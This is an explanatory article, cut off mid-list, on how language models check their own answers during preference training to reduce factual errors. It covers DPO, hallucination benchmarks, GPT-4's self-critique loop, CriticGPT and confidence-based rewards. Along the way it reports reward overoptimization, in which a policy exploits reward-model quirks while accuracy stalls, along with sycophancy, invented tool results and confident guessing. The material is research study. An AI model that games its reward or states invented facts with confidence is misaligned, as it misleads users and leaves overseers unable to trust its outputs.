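# Using a language model to check and correct itself in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to reduce factual errors

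## Training on preferences, and where a model can check itself

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF trains the model to produce answers that score well under a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. The resulting assistants still present falsehoods as fact, and since 2023 several groups have tried to reduce these errors by giving the model a part in its own training. The model may check its own answers for mistakes, rewrite those answers, score them, or supply some signal of its uncertainty.

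Having a model check its own answers is attractive largely because it costs less than hiring people to do it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites figures of about nine minutes for a professional to check one machine-written biography, and about $2,000 for 505 of them. A model's checks cost only computing time, but a model that has just written a false sentence may also approve it.

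### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model is first trained to predict ordinary text, which does not in itself favour truth. Tian and colleagues give the example of a model asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. If it always continued with "idk, probably Paris?", it would nearly always be right, but it would get a very poor training score whenever the source text worded the answer differently. It would score better by spreading its probability over many wordings and many cities, including wrong ones.

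RLHF begins with demonstrations, which are prompts and good answers written by people. Developers fine-tune the model to reproduce the answers. This fine-tuning can itself cause factual errors. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already answered reliably and 8,000 it had never got right, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy held steady. They attribute the damage to interference between similar items. Invented facts about things with realistic names made the model less accurate on what it already knew, while even a million facts about random identifier codes did almost no harm.

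Comparisons come next. The fine-tuned model produces two or more answers to a prompt $x$, and a person marks which is better. Each judgement yields a preference pair: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

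$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

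In the last step the model under training, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y) \,\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad d_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a collection of prompts $x$ and the policy's answers $y$ to them. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one produced by the demonstration step. The term $d_\theta(x,y)$ measures drift and is positive when the policy has made an answer more likely than the starting model did. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how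 strongly drift is penalized.

Without this penalty for drifting, the policy tends to earn high scores by exploiting quirks of the reward model rather than by giving better answers, which researchers call overoptimization. A similar constraint can also protect what a model already knows. When Kaplan and colleagues added a term to ordinary fine-tuning that kept the model close to its own earlier outputs, the 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

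The usual algorithm for the last step, proximal policy optimization, is hard to implement and tune. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the policy that best satisfies the objective above, the reward of an answer must equal $\beta$ times the drift on that answer, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra quantity cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. The result is a loss to minimize:

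$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y_w) - d_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average is now over the preference pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss falls when the policy, relative to the starting model, raises the probability of the preferred answer by more than that of the rejected one. DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs, so anyone who can produce pairs that favour the more accurate answer can use it to train a model to be more factually accurate.

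### Why a false answer can win

Both formulas depend on which answer somebody marked as better, and neither contains a term for truth. A person comparing two biographies of an obscure scientist will seldom look up each date, but can immediately see fluency, confidence and detail. A precise birthplace looks like knowledge, so the comparisons may favour it over an admission of ignorance, whether or not it is right.

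RLHF can turn annotators' slight preference for false answers into a strong one in the trained model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators choose a precise but false answer over an honest "I don't know" 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the false answer about 0.405 higher, since $\sigma(0.405) \approx 0.6$. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is roughly 58, so if the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained policy would choose the false one about 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, so it has the same problem. Careful annotators or a larger $\beta$ would weaken the effect. Human comparisons do not always favor the false answer, but training amplifies whatever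 preference they show.

### Counting factual errors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the user's supplied text doesn't support. For example, if a model summarizes an obituary and adds a prize that the obituary never mentions, that is a closed-domain hallucination even if the person did win the prize. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world. A checker can catch closed-domain hallucinations by comparing the model's output with the supplied text, but it needs knowledge beyond that text to catch open-domain ones.

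Suppose a model writes this invented passage, "Elin Marsk was an Estonian botanist. She was born in Tartu in 1911, studied mosses, and published a field guide in 1954." Everything in it is right except the birthplace, which was Pärnu. The passage contains six atomic claims, which are statements that a checker can test separately: Marsk was Estonian, was a botanist, was born in Tartu, was born in 1911, studied mosses, and published a field guide in 1954.

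FActScore is the share of these claims supported by a reference source, usually Wikipedia, so this biography scores five out of six, or 83%. In the version that Tian and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and a smaller model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compares each with the person's Wikipedia article. The measure needs a good reference text, and a true claim that Wikipedia omits may count as an error. It also doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out. The answer "Elin Marsk was an Estonian botanist" would score 100%, and a refusal contains no claims to score. When Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect statements separately, they found that several methods reduced the number of correct statements as well as the number of errors.

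TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as one about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. It penalizes a model for repeating popular errors, something a set of biographies hardly tests. It is a poor guide to accuracy on obscure facts like Marsk's birthplace, because there is no popular error to repeat. Refusals count as truthful, so a model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer. The test therefore separately measures how informative the answers are.

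Newer tests deal with refusals more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a set of difficult factual questions, for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Their main score is lower for a wrong answer than for an abstention, because many earlier tests reward guessing. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of incorrect answers among all incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

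By this measure, several of the strongest models still guess more often than not. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers came to about 5% of the whole set. The term "hallucination rate" also covers different measurements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its own figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured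 51% on an older version of its question set. Artificial Analysis's results also don't show which training method caused the differences between models, because they describe finished products that differ in many ways. Effort alone can change the rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort.

### Where the model can enter its own training

In preference training, a model can make the comparisons instead of people. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. This second stage gave rise to the term reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which now covers any preference training in which a model supplies the judgements. Anthropic applied the method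 mainly to harmful answers, which a judge can often assess from the text alone. But to check a claim about where Elin Marsk was born, a judge needs information that the principles don't contain.

Still, a model may be able to check a fact that it got wrong while writing. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description containing one decisive fact. In the version that identified the candidates only by name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of models from four developers. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact alone. In one illustration, the prompt describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, but the familiar association with relativity still leads the model to choose Einstein over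 Fermi. A model might catch errors like these by asking itself about the fact separately. If it never learned the fact, checking can at best lead it to drop the claim or express doubt.

Developers have put the model to work at several points in the process, and Marsk's biography shows what each involves.

The model can write the training answers. Developers ask it for several biographies of Marsk and use them, in place of text written by people, as demonstrations or as candidates for ranking. This step does not check the biographies, so the Tartu error enters the data unless something else removes it. The possible benefit, which the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests, is that the model's own answers should contain fewer facts that are new to it.

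The model can also list the errors in a finished answer. Asked to find false statements in the biography, it should return only the birthplace, but it may find nothing or flag the field guide's date, which is correct. A list of errors is not yet training data, so developers usually have the model rewrite the answer, here by changing Tartu to Pärnu or removing the birthplace. The original and the rewrite then form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. OpenAI used a loop of this kind for GPT-4. If the rewrite gives Marsk's birthplace as Tallinn, which is also wrong, training on the pair rewards one false statement over another.

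A developer can also score the claim by the model's confidence in it, without asking the model whether it is true. The developer can ask the model how likely it is that Marsk was born in Tartu, or turn the claim into a question, "In which town was the botanist Elin Marsk born?", and collect 20 answers. If nine are Tartu, seven Pärnu and four somewhere else, the most common answer, Tartu, has a share of only 45%, while a question about Marsk's year of birth might produce 1911 nineteen times. Tian and colleagues use this share as the claim's score and prefer the biography with the higher average score. The method depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that had thoroughly learned the Tartu error would give that answer all 20 times, and the false claim would get the highest possible score.

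The model can also act as a judge during training, which is called self-judging. Each time the policy writes a biography, the policy or a copy of it returns a score that becomes part of the reward $r(x,y)$. The judge may consult a source, such as an encyclopedia entry that gives Pärnu as the birthplace, or it may be reference-free and see only the biography. If the judge misses a wrong birthplace in a fixed set of answers, one error gets through. Missing such errors during training does more damage, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever the judge rewards, and the judge's scores can rise while accuracy does not.

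Finally, developers can use the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They fit a small classifier, called a probe, to these numbers, using examples of claims already labelled true or false. When the text reaches "Tartu", the probe might estimate an 80% chance that the claim is false, which lowers the training reward. The probe uses information inside the network that may never appear in an answer, without asking the model to assess its own work. Its accuracy depends heavily on the labels used to fit it.

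## GPT-4: the model lists its own errors and rewrites its answers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document, briefly describes how the company trained the model to hallucinate less. For closed-domain errors, where an answer departs from a text the user supplied, GPT-4 found its own mistakes and rewrote its answers. For open-domain errors, OpenAI started from ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false.

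### The loop

The closed-domain procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it lists none, there is nothing to rewrite.
3. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the answer and the list, and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the new answer, and again lists all hallucinations. If it lists none, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

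Suppose a prompt contains a notice from a town library and asks for a summary that uses nothing else. According to the notice, the library will close on 3 March for roof repairs and reopen in June, and members can use the Millgate branch in the meantime. GPT-4's summary gets all of this right but adds that the repairs will cost £200,000. In step 2, GPT-4 lists the cost as a hallucination. In step 3, it removes the cost but writes that the library will reopen "in early June". In step 4, it checks the new summary and finds that the notice doesn't support "early", so the process repeats. The next rewrite has "in June", and GPT-4 finds no hallucinations. OpenAI keeps the first and final summaries as a pair, with the final one marked as better.

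The final version is treated as the better answer because GPT-4 found no errors in it, and no person has to agree. OpenAI did not report how many pairs the loop produced, whether anyone checked a sample of them, or whether each repeat starts from the latest rewrite or the first answer. The loop resembles the revision step in Constitutional AI, except that the model looks for unsupported statements instead of applying written principles.

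OpenAI mixed these pairs with human trainers' rankings in the data for its reward model. The pairs have the same form as human comparisons, so training favors the corrected library summary just as if a trainer had preferred it.

GPT-4's verdicts therefore affect the policy only through the reward model. The loop does not run again during reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to generalize from the pairs it was trained on. The two library summaries differ by one unsupported figure, so comparing them isolates the error much better than comparing two summaries written separately. But if most rewrites are also shorter than the originals, or contain fewer numbers, the reward model could learn to favor short answers without figures.

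OpenAI used GPT-4 as a direct judge for refusals and harmful content. On some prompts, a copy of GPT-4 read the policy's answer, classified it with a written rubric (for example, as a refusal in the desired style), and supplied an extra reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not describe a similar reward for factual accuracy.

The loop relies on evidence in the prompt, which open-domain questions lack. For those questions, OpenAI collected real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, and gathered additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models. Users can report errors that GPT-4 lacks the knowledge to find, but they may never notice others, such as a wrong date in an obscure biography.

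### What the published numbers measure

On OpenAI's internal tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. OpenAI also credited its work on hallucinations with raising accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 30% for an unidentified earlier version to about 60%.

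None of these figures isolates the loop's effect. The 29-point difference comes closest, because it concerns the kind of error the loop targets, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have different base models, and a better base model should make fewer unsupported statements even with identical fine-tuning. Kahn (2023) interviewed several of GPT-4's developers for a Fortune article on its release. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, said that the model's size and the larger amount of pre-training data seemed to be part of the reason for its greater accuracy. Another, Ryan Lowe, said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on more examples of accurate question answering, and that GPT-4 itself had generated simulated conversations and other data for its own fine-tuning, to reduce hallucination. So GPT-4 may have helped with its own training in ways beyond the published loop.

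OpenAI measured closed-domain errors with human evaluations and with automatic ones that used GPT-4 as the classifier. The automatic evaluations could therefore miss the same errors as the training loop. For example, if GPT-4 regularly overlooks statements that change "some members" to "all members", the loop would leave those errors out of the training pairs, and the automatic evaluations would not count them. Human evaluations could expose the problem, but OpenAI did not publish separate results for the two methods.

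The 19-point figure depends on how OpenAI chose the questions. It collected real answers that had been flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and wrote factual versions where it could. If those answers came from GPT-3.5 models, which ran ChatGPT before GPT-4, the test overrepresents questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and almost any new model would look better than GPT-3.5 on it. The training data for open-domain errors also came from flagged answers, so the test probably resembles the training data more closely than ordinary use does.

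TruthfulQA gives better evidence that fine-tuning mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before fine-tuning and improved greatly after RLHF, so size and pre-training data can't explain most of the gain. But the flagged answers and the ordinary human comparisons are likelier causes of the improvement than the loop that removes unsupported details from summaries. TruthfulQA supplies no text for an answer to depart from, and in the version OpenAI used, the model chooses from a list of answers instead of writing its own. For example, GPT-4 correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but when asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. The loop has no obvious bearing on either question. OpenAI also did not check whether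 TruthfulQA questions had got into the fine-tuning data.

The results suggest that GPT-4's fine-tuning as a whole improved its factual accuracy, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the model correcting itself. OpenAI could have measured this by training two reward models on the same data, except with the loop's pairs left out for one of them, and then using each to train a policy from the same starting model, but it published no such comparison.

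### When the checker is wrong

OpenAI also did not publish the checker's error rates, so this example uses invented ones to show how they would affect the training data. Suppose GPT-4 writes 1,000 answers, 300 of which contain an error, and in step 2 it flags 70% of those 300 and 10% of the other 700.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Contains no error | 70 | 630 | 700 |
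| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

GPT-4 misses 90 errors, which produce no pairs and so add nothing to the reward model's training. The loop rewrites the other 280 answers. If every rewrite passes the second check, OpenAI gets 280 pairs, of which 70 (25%) penalize a correct answer.

In the library example, the checker might wrongly flag the sentence about the Millgate branch. The rewrite would leave it out, and the reward model would learn to prefer a summary that omits something true and useful. The effects of scattered false alarms may partly cancel out over many pairs. But if the checker keeps flagging the same kind of correct statement, such as a sum that the source implies without stating, the policy will learn to avoid such statements.

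The problem grows as the model improves. If a share $p$ of answers contain an error, and the checker flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of pairs that penalize a correct answer is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + d\,p}$$

With the numbers above, this is $0.07/0.28$, or 25%. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers contained an error, the same checker would flag 70 of them and 90 correct answers, so 56% of the pairs would penalize a correct answer. A checker that is accurate enough for a model that often makes errors may therefore do more harm than good to a model that rarely makes them.

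Repeating the process also gives false rewrites more chances to pass the check. If a prompt is so confusing that every rewrite contains an error, and each check has a 70% chance of catching it, a single check would let the rewrite through 30% of the time. Over five attempts, the chance that a false rewrite gets through and wins its pair is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, which can understate the risk. Models often fail to detect their own errors, and if GPT-4 can't detect this particular one, the first rewrite gets through every time.

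### Spotting a flaw and stating it

The loop also assumes that GPT-4 can describe whatever is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested this assumption on earlier models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarize some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize the summaries, judge whether they had flaws, and rewrite them. Because one model learned all these tasks together, the critic and the writer had the same knowledge.

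To compare verdicts with critiques, the researchers used each to choose between two summaries. With verdicts, they picked the summary to which the model gave the lower probability of a flaw. With critiques, the model criticized each summary, people judged how valid and severe the criticisms were, and the researchers picked the summary with the milder criticism. Verdicts led to better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. The models could apparently detect that a summary was poor without pointing to a fault that a person would accept.

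Verdicts also did better than critiques on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and on a reading comprehension test. Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap on summaries may arise because a model recognizes the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, and gives that writer's summary a low score without having found a mistake in it. Still, the result suggests a weakness in GPT-4's loop. The loop acts only on errors that the model lists, so a summary that GPT-4 would score poorly passes if GPT-4 can't name a fault in it.

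The results on rewriting were mixed too. Large models improved their own summaries, while small ones made little or no progress. Giving a large model a critique worked better than asking directly for an improved summary only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. Generating several direct rewrites and choosing among them seemed to work at least as well with a similar amount of computation. OpenAI doesn't mention either kind of selection in its description of the GPT-4 loop.

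Saunders and colleagues mainly wanted to help people evaluate answers. In their largest experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries with or without eight critiques from the model, and they reported about 50% more flaws with the critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice, and people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of those summaries also judged whether the reported flaws were real. They accepted 71% of the flaws reported with help and 73% of those reported without, so the critiques did not appear to make people much more gullible. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often something the summary had left out.

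### CriticGPT: showing the errors to a person

Two years later OpenAI used this idea to help the people who compare answers for RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to comment on specific passages of an answer. A person reads CriticGPT's list of errors first and can throw out the false alarms, whereas in GPT-4's loop the model's list leads directly to a training pair.

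The researchers worked on computer code, where it is relatively easy to check whether a reported problem is real. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors tested them on an existing critic and aimed for ones it missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and they knew which critiques had found the bug because they had inserted it themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

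Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse. When nobody knew what the real errors were, people often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and the researchers suspect that this produced a poorer reward model. GPT-4's hallucination loop had no planted errors to show whether the checker was right.

A search procedure then controls how many problems CriticGPT reports. It forces the model to quote another passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising continuations, and repeats this until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the critique with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones.

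For bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's by almost exactly the same margin. A person had already caught each of these bugs once, so they were fairly easy for people to spot. For the inserted bugs, which were harder, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code, but they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

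CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs, less often than ChatGPT but far more often than people did. In one published sample, a program decides whether a file is in a permitted folder by checking only the beginning of the file's path. CriticGPT correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but then exaggerated several other problems in the program.

People who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments, deleted the ones they disagreed with, and sometimes added their own. Their critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than people produced unaided. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT by itself, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. People mainly helped by removing false alarms, and the GPT-4 loop has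 no step for this.

The critics also worked to some extent outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. The comparison overstates how much a critique helps a reviewer, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had singled out. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism. But the critic was clearly better than chance at choosing which answers deserved another look.

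Critiques made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, and an early version of the critic could not find the errors in them with a single critique.

McAleese and colleagues also trained models to give a simple verdict on whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the reverse, that a verdict could succeed where a critique failed. A developer who uses only verdicts or only critiques will miss some errors that the other method would catch.

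The researchers assumed that finding more errors would produce better comparisons and therefore a better policy, but they did not train a policy to test this, which is the step that matters most for RLHF. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own into the comparisons. In the accompanying post, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI said it was beginning to use similar models in its RLHF labelling, but it reported no results from doing so.

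### What laboratories disclosed later

Since then, OpenAI has published more about measuring factual errors than about training models to avoid them. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it wrote that it had trained its models to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge. It did not disclose its method for either, including the training pairs and the reward, or indicate whether it still used the GPT-4 loop.

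The same document does describe rewards for related behavior. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. OpenAI also made some tasks impossible, for example by disabling a search tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them. The second method should discourage the model from inventing results that its tools failed to return, but it doesn't address errors that the model has no reason to doubt, such as a wrong birthplace.

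To test GPT-5, OpenAI had its earlier model o3 list the factual claims in each answer, then had other copies of o3 check them in batches of ten with a web browser. On three sets of prompts that asked for long factual answers, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, also graded by a model with web access, its share of claims with errors was 65% lower than o3's. People agreed with that grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

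The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the models had no web access. GPT-5's accuracy was 55%, against 54% for o3, and its hallucination rate was 40%, against 46%. A smaller version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 75% for its predecessor, though its accuracy was slightly lower, at 22%. It had mostly learned to decline questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI did not explain how it had taught the model to do this.

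The training overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is just as general. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, but did not describe a procedure for factual errors. The card's chapter on hallucinations has one subsection, about performance in cases flagged by users, so OpenAI still tests its models partly on user complaints.

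Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, had honesty and fewer hallucinations among its core training objectives, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the model's system card. These objectives don't show who or what checked the answers during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did publish a method in which its 2025 model, Kimi K2, judged its own answers during training.

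## FactTune-MC and SELF-EVAL: the model's confidence as the reward

GPT-4's loop compares an answer with a text in the prompt. Without such a text, a developer can use the model's confidence instead, on the theory that it is lower for claims the model made up. FactTune-MC (2023; "MC" stands for "model confidence") measures how consistently the model repeats an answer. SELF-EVAL (2024) prompts the model to judge whether a claim is true. Both methods turn the scores into preference pairs and train the policy on them with DPO.

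### Do models know what they know?

Both methods build on an Anthropic experiment by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researchers had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems, programming tasks and other questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability that the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). Accuracy was much higher among answers with a P(True) above 50% than among all answers, and the difference grew with model size.

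With no examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to judge one also helped, though less for long answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models than at judging their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

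Besides being calibrated, the scores should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A model that assigned 99% to every true claim and 98% to every false one would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 100%.

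Preference pairs record only which of two answers scored higher, so a model that is overconfident by the same amount about everything produces the same pairs as it would without the overconfidence. Uneven overconfidence does more harm, because a model that is too sure of dates but not of places will favor biographies full of dates.

### Calibration in newer models

The best recent evidence on FactTune-MC's kind of confidence comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025). They asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, and models with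 under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones.

Their explanation is that ordinary pre-training penalizes miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% probability on one kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would improve the model's text predictions, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, roughly how likely it is to give each answer. That is easier for a capital city than for the result of a long calculation, and base models did lose their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

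DPO and other reward-based training do not push a model towards calibration in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with DPO was clearly miscalibrated.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of all the training after pre-training. They asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions about 22,000 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average word-piece probability of at least 95%. Base models made between 38 and 104 such errors. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many, and in 68% of those cases they repeated the same false answer in all ten further tries. A confidence measure based on how much repeated answers vary had an AUROC of 78% on the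 base models but 51% on the tuned ones, barely better than chance.

Kadavath and colleagues had found a milder problem. Their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice tests, but flattening the probabilities with a single temperature setting largely corrected this. Flattening reduces exaggerated confidence without changing the order of the probabilities, so it can't restore a lost ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to DPO continually rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers. When they capped the gap for answers the model was uncertain about, Mistral-7B made up to 35% fewer errors with near-certain confidence than it did with standard DPO.

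Another weakness of P(True) is that chat models assign higher values to answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models on the same answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's text. P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Developers can reduce this bias without retraining by presenting the answer as the user's, but the tuned models remained less well calibrated than their base versions.

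Companies often hide their models' probabilities, so outside researchers ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%.

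Stated confidence seems most reliable in models that reason before answering and on questions of plain fact. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.94 in five reasoning models and 0.48 in the others. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better calibrated on trivia than on logic or mathematics. On logic problems, Claude's average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 34 to 47 percentage points after it worked through them. The gap can be larger still on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 87 open conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On average, it estimated its chance of success at 62%, and it resolved 10% of the conjectures.

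Writing biographies mostly requires recall, so confidence should be more useful there than in mathematics. The evidence also suggests it is better to take the confidence from a base model, even when the policy is a chat model. FactTune-MC and SELF-EVAL both started from base models.

### How FactTune-MC scores an answer

Tian and colleagues built preference pairs in five steps:

1. Llama-1-7B, a base model from Meta, writes several answers to a prompt.
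2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question.
3. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times.
4. A simple program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring words such as "the". The largest group's share of the 20 answers is the claim's score.
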